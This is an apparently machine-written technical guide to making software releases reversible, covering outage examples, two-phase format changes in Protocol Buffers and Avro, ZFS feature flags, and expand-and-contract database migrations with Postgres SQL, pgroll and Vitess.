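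A bad setting can also keep an outage going after someone has corrected it. On 23 September 2010, many users could not reach Facebook for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in more than four years. Facebook's programs automatically checked the settings they read from a cache and replaced any that looked invalid with a new copy from a database (Facebook, 2010). This worked when only the cached copy was wrong. That day, someone changed the stored value itself to one that the programs treated as invalid, so every program fetched the same bad value from the database.

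Hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases. When a query failed, the programs treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the cache entry, which caused more queries. This cycle continued after Facebook had fixed the original problem, because the overload kept emptying the cache. Facebook had to turn off the site to stop all traffic to the databases, then let people back slowly.

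Facebook doesn't mention rolling back a program, and a rollback would probably not have ended the outage unless the older version handled database errors differently. The review should therefore cover what each program does when it reads an invalid value or when the store doesn't respond. In either case, keeping the last valid value for a while is usually safer than deleting it. Microsoft's network gateways did something similar in September 2026 when they loaded older settings from their own storage.

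### Search indexes and other derived data

Derived data is anything a program calculates from other data and saves for later use. A search index, for example, lists the documents in which each word appears. Suppose a new version reduces "running" and "runs" to "run", both in the index and in search terms. After a rollback, the old version looks up "running" in that index, finds no entry and returns no results. It reports no error, because a search with no results is normal.

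A team can in principle rebuild derived data from the original, but the rebuild may take too long to help during an incident. An index of 50 million documents would take about seven hours to rebuild at 2,000 documents a second. It is safer to build the new index beside the old one and keep updating both until the team is confident that it won't roll back. This takes more storage and extra writes, but it lets the team roll back without rebuilding any data.

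Formatted text can cause the same trouble. GitLab stores an HTML copy of comments that users write in Markdown, a simple formatting language. After the conversion rules changed, GitLab found that editing a comment could save a badly formatted version if the stored copy had been made under different rules. Viewing the comment first would normally have refreshed the copy, but while two versions of GitLab were running, another user could view the same comment through a server on the other version and change the copy back.

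### Data on users' devices

An operator can roll back its own servers in minutes, but it can't make users return to an older app. Users also install new versions at different times, so the full effect may appear days later. In early February 2026, new versions of two popular apps began sending GitHub's servers more than ten times as many read requests as before. The increase became visible only as people updated. On 9 February, it combined with Monday's normal peak and a change that refreshed cached settings every two hours instead of every twelve, overloading a database. GitHub quickly identified the cache change as a cause, but took much longer to find out why the read requests kept increasing.

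Web pages have a shorter-lived version of this problem. A browser tab opened before a rollback keeps running the new page code and sending requests to the old servers until the user reloads it. Links can last much longer. When GitLab changed the addresses of some pages, users on new servers shared the new addresses, which did not work for people on old servers. After a full rollback, links like these would fail for everyone, and the operator can't edit them in other people's emails.

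Software that the operator doesn't control may also read files on a device. Apps that use the Vulkan graphics system can save prepared graphics code and give it back to the device's driver the next time they start. The driver is supposed to ignore data it can't use. Roblox's *Creating a Robust Pipeline Cache with Vulkan* (2021) reports that some drivers return an error instead, and argues that the app should not shut down because of it. The app can try again without the saved file and prepare the code afresh.

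A team has to handle problems with software on users' devices mostly from its servers. Before releasing a new version of an app, the team should check that the server version it might roll back to accepts the new app's requests. It should also build in a way to switch off the new feature from the server. If the app itself is faulty, the team usually releases a roll-forward fix, which will again reach users gradually.

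### Three classes of release

After the review, the team can put the release in one of three classes based on the listed change that is hardest to reverse, so a single irreversible change makes the whole release irreversible, even if all the others are harmless.

A release is reversible by code alone if the old version can read everything the new one will write and still has everything it needs. A normal code reviewer can approve it, and the engineer on duty should be able to roll it back without asking anyone. The old program and its configuration must be available, along with the results of the read tests. A release may stay in this class for only a limited time. For example, MongoDB lets customers of its hosted database service upgrade the program but delay certain changes to its internal data structures for up to four weeks. Rolling back is harder once they allow those changes, so the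 review should record when that will happen and who decides.

A release is reversible with a stated data step if somebody must change or remove data to make the rollback work. For example, before returning from MongoDB 5.0 to 4.4, an administrator must remove any time series collections, a kind of data store that 4.4 can't use (MongoDB). An administrator who doesn't first copy the data elsewhere will lose it. The owner of the store and the person who runs the service should both approve this kind of release. They need a script that someone has tested on a realistic copy of the data, and a person on duty with permission to run it. They also need a measured running time for the script, because the rollback will take at least that long.

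The second approver is there because developers may overlook problems that affect the people who run their software. Kubernetes' *KEP-1194* (2019) gives this as a reason for the project's own review, in which each feature has a named approver and an automated check blocks any feature without that person's approval. *KEP-1194* also notes that a shortage of reviewers could delay good work. Kubernetes reviews every feature this way, but a smaller team could reasonably reserve the extra approval for releases that can't be undone by reverting the code alone.

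A release is one-way if no practical data step would make the old version safe to run again. It may delete the only copy of something, or save data on devices that the operator can't reach. GitLab's procedure for retiring a type of job includes a database script that removes any jobs still waiting, and its reverse step contains only a comment that the removal cannot be undone. GitLab limits the risk by first releasing a version that no longer creates those jobs and does nothing when it runs an old one, so nobody should need the jobs by the time the script deletes them.

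The person responsible for the service and its data should approve a one-way release, with the agreement of whoever will be on duty. They should first ask whether the team can divide the change into reversible parts, as AWS usually does, and how much the new feature has already been used. Kubernetes' *KEP-5241* calls it "irresponsible" to make a feature permanent without real-world experience of it, and requires a way to disable any feature the first time it is on by default. If the release goes ahead, the team needs a recent backup that it has successfully restored, a way to stop the new version from writing, and developers available to prepare a roll-forward fix. The team should also agree beforehand on the last point at which it can still cancel, such as just before the first deletion.

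## Changing a stored data format in two releases

With two-phase deployment, which adds the ability to read a new format one release before the program starts writing it, a team can roll back either release by itself. AWS uses the example of a service that stores its data as XML, a text format, and has to move to JSON, another text format. If the team did this in a single release, the upgraded servers would write JSON while the others could still read only XML. With two releases, there are three versions to consider:

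| Version | Reads | Writes | Data in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the current version | XML | XML | XML |
| V2, which AWS calls "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | XML |
| V3, which AWS calls "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | XML and JSON |

### Checking each rollback

The condition for a safe rollback, that the old version correctly reads everything in the store, holds for two of the three possible rollbacks:

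- **V2 to V1:** This is safe however long V2 has been running, because V2 writes only XML.
- **V3 to V2:** This is safe because V2 reads both formats. It starts writing XML again, and the JSON objects stay as they are.
- **V3 to V1:** This is unsafe once V3 has saved anything, because V1 can't read JSON.

Once V3 saves its first object, V2 becomes the oldest version that is safe to run, and rolling back V3 doesn't change that. Suppose V3 runs for ten minutes and saves 3,000 objects before the team returns to V2. The next day, an engineer finds a memory leak in V2 and wants to roll back to V1. This would have been safe before V3 ran, but now V1 would fail on those 3,000 objects. V2 could make V1 safe again by loading each of them and saving it as XML. Otherwise, the team should block V1 in its deployment tool.

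### Precautions between the releases

Before releasing V3, the team must confirm that every server is running V2. Deployment tools often report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. Suppose a tool accepts 190 out of 200, and the other ten are still on V1. After V3 goes out, those ten fail whenever they receive a request for a JSON object. If requests are spread evenly, the error rate starts near zero and rises towards 5% as JSON replaces XML. Installing V2 on the ten servers would repair them, but rolling back V3 would not. The AWS article describes a change like this to DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in which every one of its many servers was checked after each phase.

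The team should also leave a bake period between V2 and V3, which at AWS is usually a few days. This gives faults in V2 time to appear while V1 is still safe to roll back to. If the team had released V3 an hour after V2, the memory leak would probably have been in both versions, and the only remedy would have been a roll-forward fix. A few days won't reveal every fault, though. For example, a bake period in the middle of the month doesn't test a job that sends invoices at the end of each month.

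Eventually the team will want a fourth version, V4, without the XML reader. Before releasing it, the team must finish the backfill, which rewrites every remaining XML object as JSON, because V4 can't read XML. Users may edit the same data while the backfill runs, so it should save an object only if nobody has changed that object since the backfill loaded it. It also makes sense to wait before starting the backfill and to keep the XML originals for a while, because if the new JSON writer drops a field, the backfill would spread that fault to every old object.

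The team should roll back from V4 one version at a time, returning every server to V3 before moving any to V2. V2 can read everything in the store, but during a gradual rollback straight from V4 to V2, the V2 servers would write XML that the remaining V4 servers couldn't read.

When one program writes data and another reads it, AWS upgrades readers before writers and rolls back writers before readers. For example, a shop's website might put orders in a queue for a warehouse program. The warehouse program must be able to read JSON before the website sends any. In a rollback, the website must first stop sending JSON, and the warehouse program must clear the JSON orders from the queue before it returns to its old version. A script that rolls programs back in the order of their release would wrongly start with the warehouse program. Releasing both programs together doesn't solve the problem.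 Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to a widely used data format from Google, warns that clients and servers never update at exactly the same time and that one may roll back without the other.

### When a changed number is a format change

A format change can look like an ordinary change to a number, as in AWS's heartbeat example, where a new release lengthens the interval between signals from five seconds to ten. Two-phase deployment also prevents the lost connections this change could otherwise cause. In the Prepare release, every server accepts gaps of up to ten seconds but still sends a signal every five. In the Activate release, the servers start sending one every ten seconds.

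A team can undo both of these releases, one after the other, because heartbeats aren't stored. Once every server is back on the Prepare version, no server is sending ten-second signals, and the team can safely return to the original version. AWS's warning against undoing both phases applies to stored data.

Making a number field larger can also need two phases. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* allows developers to change a 32-bit integer to a 64-bit one if they write only values that fit in 32 bits until every program has the new definition. But if the field holds an order number that rises by one with each sale, the second phase starts on the day the number passes 2,147,483,647, without a release. The team should work out that date in advance, because versions with the 32-bit definition will misread order numbers from then on.

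### What serialization formats solve

AWS generally avoids inventing its own formats, because established ones such as Protocol Buffers already handle many common changes. In Protocol Buffers, developers give each field a number, which is saved in the data instead of the field's name. Adding a field is safe because old code skips numbers it doesn't recognise. If a field is removed, old code can still parse the data because it uses a default, such as zero or empty text, for the missing value. It may still do the wrong thing with that default, such as treating a missing price as zero.

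If the new version stops writing a field that the old version requires, the old version rejects every new record after a rollback. The current form of Protocol Buffers, proto3, has no required fields. Its documentation recommends marking single-value fields as "optional", which lets a program distinguish a missing value from a zero that someone entered.

In Protocol Buffers, developers must never give a deleted field's number to a new field, because the format cannot detect the reuse. Suppose field 7 once held staff notes about a customer, and a later version uses it for the customer's public profile. After a rollback, the old version saves staff notes in field 7. When the team releases the new version again, that version publishes the notes as the customer's profile. Developers can prevent this by adding the deleted number to a "reserved" list, which makes the compiler reject any reuse of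 it.

Apache Avro, another common format, stores neither field names nor field numbers with each value. A program needs the writer's schema to read the data, so files should always include it. The Avro library compares that schema with the reader's. It ignores extra fields and fills in missing ones from the reader's defaults, but reports an error if a missing field has no default.

### A field that disappears

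When old code drops a new field from a record, the harm may come only after the team releases the new version again. Suppose a new version adds a field recording whether a customer has refused phone calls. The team rolls back for an unrelated reason and releases the new version again a week later.

| Program | What happens | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Ana refuses phone calls | Name: Ana; city: Leeds; no calls: yes |
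| Old version, after the rollback | Ana moves, and the program copies the fields it recognises into a new record | Name: Ana; city: York |
| New version, released again | The program finds no value and uses the default, "no" | Name: Ana; city: York; no calls: no |

The company can now phone Ana against her wishes. Neither version reported an error.

The old version can prevent this loss by keeping unknown fields when it saves a record. AWS designs its programs to do this where feasible, and says new fields then don't need a two-phase deployment. Protocol Buffers keeps unknown fields in its binary format, but loses them if a program converts the record to JSON or builds a new record by copying one field at a time. In Avro, the old program ignores the extra field, so the field is lost if it saves the record under its own schema.

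Keeping an unknown field can cause a different error. If the new version had also stored map coordinates for Ana's home, the old version would have changed her city to York and kept the coordinates for Leeds. A delivery driver who followed the coordinates would then go to the wrong city. Software that reads a field calculated from other fields should therefore check that it still matches them, or the new version should recalculate it after a rollback.

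### Enumerated values

An enumerated value is one choice from a fixed list, such as the status of an order. Old code may read a status that was added after the code was written. According to Protocol Buffers' *Enum Behavior*, if the list is "open", the program receives the unknown number and can handle it, but if the list is "closed", the program treats the field as empty and uses the default.

If a new version adds the status "on hold" and the default is "ready to ship", an old program with a closed list of statuses would read "on hold" as "ready to ship" and ship the order. For this reason, the Protocol Buffers documentation recommends that the default mean only "unspecified".

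Closed lists can also change the order of stored values. If a field contains the values 0, 2, 1, 2 and the old program doesn't recognise 2, it saves them as 0, 1, 2, 2. This would scramble an order's status history. Protocol Buffers treats all lists as open in Go and C# but as closed in Dart, so a team whose programs use several languages has to test each one.

Avro stores an enumerated value as its position in the list. If the old list is "new, paid, shipped" and the new one is "new, paid, packed, shipped", a packed order has position 2, counting from zero. An old program that used only its own list would read it as a shipped order. With the writer's schema, the program can identify the value as "packed", which its own list lacks, and it uses its default if it has one or reports an error if it doesn't. Before version 1.9.0, an unknown value was always an error, and a user complained in Apache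 Avro's *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value* that nobody could add a value without breaking old readers. The default helps only if it was already in the version that the team rolls back to. Even then, an old program that saves the record replaces "packed" with the default, so the original value can be lost.

### Version stamps

AWS marks its stored data with a format version, which it numbers separately from its software releases. Most releases don't change the format, so if AWS used the release number instead, an old program that rejects data marked with a newer version would reject data it could read. Avro can identify the format with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the schema. With a million schemas, the chance that any two share a 64-bit fingerprint is about 3 in 100 million.

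A stamp lets old code stop with a clear error instead of misreading data in a new format, although the old code still can't read that data. During the backfill, the team can also count the items that still have the old stamp and keep the old reader until there are none.

### ZFS: new software on an old disk format

In the file system ZFS, installing new software and changing the disk format are separate steps. ZFS manages disks in groups called pools. Existing pools keep their old format and continue to work after an administrator installs new software, according to Debian's manual page for *zpool upgrade*, the command that enables new format features.

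ZFS originally had a single format number that increased with every change. OpenZFS's *Feature Flags* explains that this suited development by one organisation. Once several groups were developing ZFS, each new number would have needed agreement from all of them, so OpenZFS, the shared open-source project, now gives each format change its own name. FreeBSD's *zpool-features* describes three states for each of these features:

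| State | Format on disk | Can software without the feature open the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Old | Yes |
| Enabled | Old, but ZFS may change it at any time | Yes, until the feature becomes active |
| Active | New | No, although some features still allow read-only access |

An administrator can't disable a ZFS feature after enabling it, so OpenZFS on OS X's *Pool upgrade* calls the upgrade a one-way process and urges users to think before starting. According to the manual, older software can still open the pool until ZFS writes something in the new format. For block cloning, which avoids storing a second copy of the same data, that happens with the first cloned block. When ZFS frees the last cloned block, the feature returns to "enabled", and older software can use the pool again. Other features become active as soon as an administrator enables them and stay active permanently.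 One of these changes the format of the error log, so a routine upgrade can stop older software from using the pool before anyone has used a new feature.

It is therefore sensible to run new ZFS software for some weeks before upgrading any pools. The administrator can also limit a pool to a list of features that older software supports, or use the "legacy" setting to prevent any features from being enabled by accident. ZFS normally warns about disabled features, which might tempt an administrator to enable them too soon, but when a list is set, it leaves out any that are not on it.

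Each file system in a ZFS pool has its own format version, which the command described in OpenZFS's *zfs-upgrade* (2019) can only increase. Older software can't open an upgraded file system or read copies sent from its new snapshots. Before upgrading, an administrator should check the ZFS version on any backup server that will receive those copies.

Checkpoints are another way to roll back. Debian's *zpool-checkpoint* describes a command that records the state of a whole pool so that an administrator can return to it later. As with other restores, returning to the checkpoint discards anything written after it.

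### What the method costs

Two-phase deployment slows down delivery. Suppose the XML service holds 200 million objects and its backfill converts 500 a second, so the backfill takes about four and a half days. If the team waits three days between V2 and V3, and another three before the backfill, it can't release V4 until about eleven days after V2. A single release might have taken an afternoon. The extra time is almost certainly worthwhile for customers' only copies of their documents, but it may not be for a cache that the program can easily rebuild. Database tables need a similar sequence, called expand and contract, which usually has more steps.

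Developers also have to maintain two readers until the backfill is complete, and test a rollback from each release separately. The Protocol Buffers guide recommends separate definitions for stored data and for messages between programs, so that a team can change its storage without affecting its clients. The team must then write and maintain code that translates between the two, although the guide argues that the benefit quickly outweighs this work once storage has to change.

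Splitting a change across two releases doesn't help if the meaning of a value changes but its format stays the same. Suppose a new version stores prices in cents instead of euros, in the same field. It stores €20 as 2,000, which the old version reads as €2,000. A first release that only adds support for reading the new format is useless, because the old code can already read the number. Changing a default has a similar effect. If an empty time limit used to mean 30 seconds and now means 60, the two versions will treat the same record differently, even though the stored data hasn't changed.

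The team can usually solve this by making the new meaning visible in the format, for example with a new field called "price in cents". V2 would read the new field when it is present and otherwise convert the old one, but would still write only euros. V3 would write cents in the new field and leave the old one empty, so no program could confuse cents with euros.

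## Changing a database schema by expand and contract

Changing a database schema takes more steps than changing a file format because old and new code have to share one schema. If a team renames a column in a single step, every query that uses the old name fails immediately. Expand and contract avoids this by adding the new structure beside the old one, moving the data and code to it, and then removing the old structure.

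The pattern began as a way to change code. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits it to the programmer Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk called "The Limited Red Society". Testing tools show failures in red, and the pattern keeps a program's tests passing throughout a change. Danilo Sato's 2014 article "Parallel Change", on Martin Fowler's website, set out the three phases of expand, migrate and contract. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2021) expected many developers to know the pattern from databases.

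### The orders table

An online shop has a table of 200 million orders and ships about 100,000 a day. A yes/no column, `shipped`, records whether an order has left the warehouse. The shop wants to replace it with a `status` column that has four values: "new", "packed", "shipped" and "returned". The change takes six steps and three new versions of the program:

| Step | Program in service | Reads | Writes | Oldest safe version afterwards |
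|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add `status` | V1 | `shipped` | `shipped` | V1 |
| 2. Write both columns | V2 | `shipped` | Both | V1 |
| 3. Backfill `status` | V2 | `shipped` | Both | V1 |
| 4. Read `status` | V3 | `status` | Both | V1, unless old code would mishandle returned orders |
| 5. Stop writing `shipped` | V4 | `status` | `status` | V3 |
| 6. Drop `shipped` | V4 | `status` | `status` | V4 |

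The last column assumes that the team rolls back one version at a time.

### Step 1: add the new column

The SQL in this example is for Postgres, a widely used database system.

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN status text;
```

The program doesn't change, and V1 ignores the empty column. The team should still run V1's tests against the new table, because some databases reject an `INSERT` that doesn't name its columns once the table has an extra one. The team can undo this step by dropping the column, without rolling back the program or losing data.

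A database locks other users out of a table while it changes the table's structure. Adding an empty column takes milliseconds, but the command first has to wait for running queries to finish, and new queries wait behind it. With the two-second limit, the command fails if it can't get the lock in time, and the team can try again later. Adding a column with a default value is riskier. *Migration Operations*, part of the manual for the web framework Django, warns that older databases may rewrite the whole table. Customers couldn't use the table until the rewrite finished or the team cancelled it. The manual recommends adding the column without a default and setting the default afterwards.

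The database also determines what a failed migration leaves behind. Postgres can run structural changes in a transaction, a group of commands that takes effect completely or not at all. MySQL and Oracle can't, so a migration that fails halfway leaves its earlier changes in place. Developers then have to reverse them by hand, according to the Ruby on Rails guide. On these databases, it's safer to make only one structural change in each migration.

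### Step 2: write both columns

V2 still reads `shipped` but writes each change to both columns, which is a dual write:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET shipped = true, status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 42;
```

The command changes both columns or neither. Hodgson (2023) describes the same step for a blog in which one program writes posts and another reads them, and only the program that writes posts has to change at this point. In the shop, several programs may write to the table, including the website, the warehouse system and import scripts, and the team has to change all of them.

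V2 doesn't use "packed" or "returned" yet, so the two columns should always agree. Once every server is running V2, the team can check the orders created since then:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE created_at > '2026-10-05 12:00'
  AND status IS DISTINCT FROM
      CASE WHEN shipped THEN 'shipped' ELSE 'new' END;
```

The result should be zero. `IS DISTINCT FROM` means "differs from" and also catches empty values.

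Rolling back to V1 loses no order data, because V2 has kept `shipped` up to date. But V1 doesn't update `status`. Suppose V2 saves an order as "new", the team rolls back, and V1 marks the order as shipped. The row now has "yes" in `shipped` and "new" in `status`. This can also happen during the release of V2, if a server still running V1 marks an order created by a V2 server as shipped. The backfill therefore has to correct wrong values as well as fill in empty ones, and it can't start until no servers are running V1.

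### Step 3: backfill the old orders

The backfill converts the orders that existed before V2. A script runs this command for the first 5,000 order numbers, then for the next 5,000, and so on:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = CASE WHEN shipped THEN 'shipped' ELSE 'new' END
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000
  AND status IS DISTINCT FROM
      CASE WHEN shipped THEN 'shipped' ELSE 'new' END;
```

If the order numbers have no gaps, 200 million rows make 40,000 batches. At half a second each, they take about 5.6 hours. If the script pauses for half a second after each batch to leave the database free for customers, the backfill takes about 11 hours.

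A single command could convert the whole table, but it would keep every row it had changed locked until it finished. Someone trying to update one of those orders might wait for hours. If an engineer cancelled the command after five hours, the database would undo all its changes. With batches, an update waits about half a second at most, and cancelling loses only one batch.

Some backfill scripts load rows into a program, work out the new values there and save them. Staff and customers may change an order in the meantime:

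| Time | Event | `shipped` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The backfill loads order 42 and works out "new" | No | Empty |
| 10:00:00.2 | V2 marks the order as shipped | Yes | Shipped |
| 10:00:00.4 | The backfill saves "new" | Yes | New |

Once V3 starts reading `status`, the warehouse may send this order a second time. The SQL command above avoids the problem because it reads `shipped` and writes `status` in one operation. If V2 is changing the row at that moment, Postgres waits for V2 to finish and then uses the new value. A script that has to calculate values outside the database can add a condition such as `AND shipped = false` when it saves, to skip any order that has shipped since it loaded the row.

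The program can also overwrite values that the backfill has written. Many programs load a whole row, change one field and save every field. Suppose V2 loads an old order to correct the address while `status` is still empty. The backfill then fills in `status`, and V2 saves the whole row, which empties `status` again. To prevent this, V2 should save only the fields it has changed.

After the backfill, the team runs the check from step 2 on the whole table, without the date condition. The team can stop the backfill or roll back to V1 at any point without losing order data, although it must repeat the backfill after V1 has been in service. A rule that makes the database reject orders with an empty `status` can wait until the team no longer needs V1. V1 doesn't supply a status, so under that rule it couldn't save new orders, and V2 would become the oldest safe version.

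### Step 4: read the new column

V3 reads `status` but still writes both columns, which keeps `shipped` correct so the team can roll back to V2. Before releasing V3, the team can have V2 read both columns for a share of requests, act on `shipped` and log any differences.

At first, V3 should write only "new" and "shipped". A feature flag can hold back the other two values during the bake period, because they complicate a rollback. A packed order fits "no" in the old column, but a returned order fits neither value well. If V3 stores "yes" for a returned order, V2 will treat it as delivered and might ask the customer for a review. If V3 stores "no", V2 might put the order on the warehouse's list and send it out again. "Yes" seems safer, but the team must check what V2 does with shipped orders before turning on the flag.

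V2 could also erase the new values. If it set `status` from `shipped` every time it saved an order, correcting the address on a returned order would change its status to "shipped". V2 should therefore write `status` only when it changes `shipped`. The team has to build this into V2 from the start, although V2 never marks an order as returned.

To get back to V1, the team should first return every server to V2. Otherwise, V1 servers would update only `shipped` while V3 servers were still reading `status`. After a period on V1, some statuses will be out of date, and running the original backfill again would erase every "packed" and "returned". The repair should touch only rows in which `status` is empty or the columns contradict each other:

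```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = CASE WHEN shipped THEN 'shipped' ELSE 'new' END
WHERE status IS NULL
   OR shipped <> (status IN ('shipped', 'returned'));
```

### Step 5: stop writing the old column

V4 reads and writes only `status`. If the database requires a value in `shipped`, the team has to remove that rule before the release, or V4 won't be able to save new orders:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN shipped DROP NOT NULL;
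```

The old column is still in the table, but the team can't safely go back to V2 once V4 has shipped an order, because V4 doesn't update `shipped`. After a day, V4 has shipped about 100,000 orders. Those that existed before the release still have "no" in `shipped`, and newer ones have no value there. V2 would read these rows without an error. It would list shipped orders for dispatch a second time if they still had "no", and its search for "no" would miss new orders that were still waiting.

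V3 remains safe because it reads `status`. To make V2 safe as well, the team first returns every server to V3, which starts writing both columns again. It then copies the missing values back:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET shipped = (status IN ('shipped', 'returned'))
WHERE updated_at >= '2026-10-20 12:00';
```

If 200,000 orders have changed since the release of V4, this takes 40 batches, or about 20 seconds, as long as the database can find the changed rows quickly. Without a column that records when each row last changed, the script has to scan the whole table again, which takes another 5.6 hours.

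Before releasing this step, the team has to check the code and the database's query logs for anything that still reads `shipped`. The logs should cover at least a month, because a shorter period could miss a monthly finance report, which would then keep reading the stale column and give wrong totals.

### Step 6: drop the old column

Before dropping the column, the team can rename it for a week or two. Any query that still uses the old name then fails with a clear error, and the team can restore the name in moments. If no errors appear, it drops the column:

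```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN shipped_old;
```

The program stays on V4. V3 can't run any more because it writes to the `shipped` column, which no longer exists. Adding an empty `shipped` column would make V3 work again, since V3 never reads it. V2 would also need the values, so the team would have to fill in the column for all 200 million orders.

The drop also deletes the original values, which the team would need if it later found a mistake in the backfill. A separate table with each order's number and `shipped` value would probably take up less than 10 GB, so it's worth keeping for some months. When Django drops a column in Postgres, it also drops anything that depends on the column, such as views, which are saved queries that programs can use like tables. Adding the column again doesn't restore them.

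### Why down migrations disappoint

A down migration is a script meant to reverse a schema migration. Suppose the shop had made its whole change in one migration that added `status`, converted the rows and dropped `shipped`. The down migration would look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN shipped boolean;
UPDATE orders SET shipped = (status IN ('shipped', 'returned'));
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN status;
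```

The script runs without an error, and V1 works again. But four values don't fit into two, so if the team later repeats the original migration, it gets different data:

| `status` before | `shipped` after the down migration | `status` after migrating again |
|---|---|---|
| New | No | New |
| Packed | No | New |
| Shipped | Yes | Shipped |
| Returned | Yes | Shipped |

The shop can no longer tell which orders were returned. The down migration also delays the rollback, because it has to convert 200 million rows first.

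Migration tools can usually restore a structure, but not the data that was in it. According to the Ruby on Rails guide, the framework can automatically reverse the removal of a column only if the developer has given the column's type, which is enough to recreate the column but not its contents. The guide also has a sample migration that sets every product's price to "free". Its down script, which is meant to undo the change, finds the free products and sets their price to the text "original_price". The sample only illustrates the syntax, but a real script would also have trouble recovering the old prices, because the migration has overwritten them. For migrations that destroy data, the guide recommends a down script that stops with an error.

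Django can reverse the removal of a column if the column may be empty or has a default value, but this doesn't restore the lost data. It can't automatically reverse a developer's own SQL or Python code, so trying to reverse such a migration raises an error unless the developer has supplied the reverse code. A developer can avoid the error by supplying a reverse step that does nothing, which is reasonable if the old program can use the converted data. Otherwise, the command will report success even though the old program will misread the data.

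In Flyway, a migration tool from the software company Redgate, down migrations are called "undo" scripts. Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* says that relying on them alone isn't viable, because recovering a dropped table or column requires a backup. Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* adds that no script generated from the database's structure could restore deleted data. Undo scripts also assume that the original migration finished. Redgate's *Undo migrations* gives the example of a ten-statement migration that might fail at the first, fifth, seventh or tenth statement. If the database can't undo a partial migration, a script that reverses all ten statements won't help. Redgate suggests keeping the database compatible with every version of the code in service, so that a team can roll back the code alone. Expand and contract maintains this compatibility up to step 5.

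OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, abandoned down migrations after a discussion in January 2015. *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations* lists the reasons: many migrations converted data in ways that were hard or impossible to reverse, the down scripts had received little testing, and there was no demand for them. The project told operators to restore a known good copy of the database instead. This is more reliable than running an untested script, but a shop that restored yesterday's copy would lose a day's orders.

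Down migrations are still useful on a developer's own machine, where the data doesn't matter. In production, they can also remove something the new program has never used, such as the empty column from step 1. When a live database needs its old structure back, Redgate generally prefers a new migration that recreates it, because this keeps the record of changes complete. The new migration can't recover lost data either.

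### Tools that keep the old form alive

Two tools avoid some of these problems by keeping the old structure for a time after introducing the new one. One is pgroll, an open-source tool for Postgres that the database company Xata released in October 2023. During a migration, the old and new programs use separate sets of views based on the same tables. In the shop's case, pgroll would add `status` to the table, but V1's view would include only `shipped` and the new version's view only `status`. The team supplies a conversion in each direction, and pgroll applies it whenever either program writes. This replaces V2 and V3, so the shop's developers wouldn't have to implement the dual write themselves.

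According to pgroll's documentation, a team can roll back at any point during a migration, but completing the migration removes the old schema, and going back then requires a new migration. The "instant rollback" promised in Xata's *Zero-downtime, reversible* is therefore available only until the migration is completed. The article also promises "no data loss", which holds if the old schema can store everything the new program wrote. The same condition applies to a rollback without the tool. For example, if the new program has marked 30,000 orders as returned, pgroll will have converted each of them to "yes" in `shipped`. Rolling back removes the `status` column, and with it the only record of those returns. The team also has to return every server to the old program before running pgroll's rollback command, because the command removes the views that the new program uses.

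Vitess, a system for running MySQL databases across many machines, can revert a migration after it has finished. To change a table, Vitess builds a new copy with the new structure, keeps the copy up to date while users continue to work, and then swaps the two tables. It keeps the old table and records where in the database's change log the swap happened. To revert, it applies the changes logged since then to the old table and swaps the tables again. According to Vitess' *Revertible migrations*, a revert can be much quicker than the original migration because Vitess doesn't have to copy the whole table again.

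Vitess can revert a migration only within 24 hours, and only if it was the last successful one on that table. Some reverts fail because of data saved since the migration. If the migration enlarged a number column and a program has since stored a number too large for the old column, Vitess can't restore the old column with that number in it. If the migration removed a rule against duplicates and users have since created some, the revert may also fail. Vitess can't determine in advance whether a revert will work, so a team may find out only during an incident.

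In the shop's case, Vitess could restore the `shipped` column the day after step 6. The column would contain the data it had when the team dropped it, which would have been out of date since the release of V4. V3 could run again, but V2 would still misread the orders. Reverting the addition of `status` would remove every "packed" and "returned" value from the table in use, much as with pgroll. Vitess can also revert a revert, which should bring `status` back if the team acts within the time limit.

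| Tool | Can go back | Can't go back, or loses data |
|---|---|---|
| pgroll | Until the team completes the migration | After completion; values that only the new column can hold |
| Vitess | For 24 hours after the migration finishes | After a later migration on the same table; when new data doesn't fit the old structure |

Neither tool covers caches, queued messages or other stores outside the database.

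### Objections to the method

The most common complaint about expand and contract is that it takes too long. A shop that waits three days after V2, a week after V3 and a month after V4 needs about six weeks to replace one column, though the work itself might take a developer only a few days. During those weeks, anyone who changes the orders table has to account for both columns. A team can shorten the schedule for a table that matters less, but the wait between V3 and V4 is the most important one to keep, because rolling back to V2 is no longer safe once an order has shipped under V4.

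Teams also tend to stop before the last step, which is removing the old column. Xata's *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll* describes databases that become bloated because developers add fields and never clean up. The extra storage usually matters less than the risk that a new developer finds a column called `shipped` two years later and uses it in a report. A yes/no column for 200 million orders takes only roughly 200 MB. If the team can't drop the old column soon, it should at least rename it. It helps to write the removal migration at the same time as the first one and give someone a date for running it.

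Dual writes can also leave the old and new columns with different values. This is unlikely when one command updates both columns in the same row, but a forgotten import script or a manual correction may change only one of them. The risk is greater if the old and new structures are in separate databases, because one write can succeed and the other fail. A trigger, which is code the database runs whenever a row changes, can keep two columns consistent whichever program makes the change. The team should also run the comparison query every night from step 2 until step 5, counting "returned" as shipped once that value is in use. When the columns disagree, the one the program currently reads is usually right, because staff would probably have noticed a mistake in it.

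### When to stop the service instead

For some changes, it's simpler to take the service offline, make a backup, convert everything and bring the service back up on the new version. Redgate considers a database rollback acceptable if the database has not been used since the change, because no new data has come in. For the same reason, the team can restore the backup without losing anything until the service is back up.

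Stopping the service to convert the data suits a small table or a service that people don't need at night. An office tool with 50,000 rows could convert them in about five seconds at the speed of the shop's backfill, so six weeks of dual writes would be wasted effort. Stopping may also be the only practical choice if no rule can convert the new data into the old form, because dual writes depend on such a rule.

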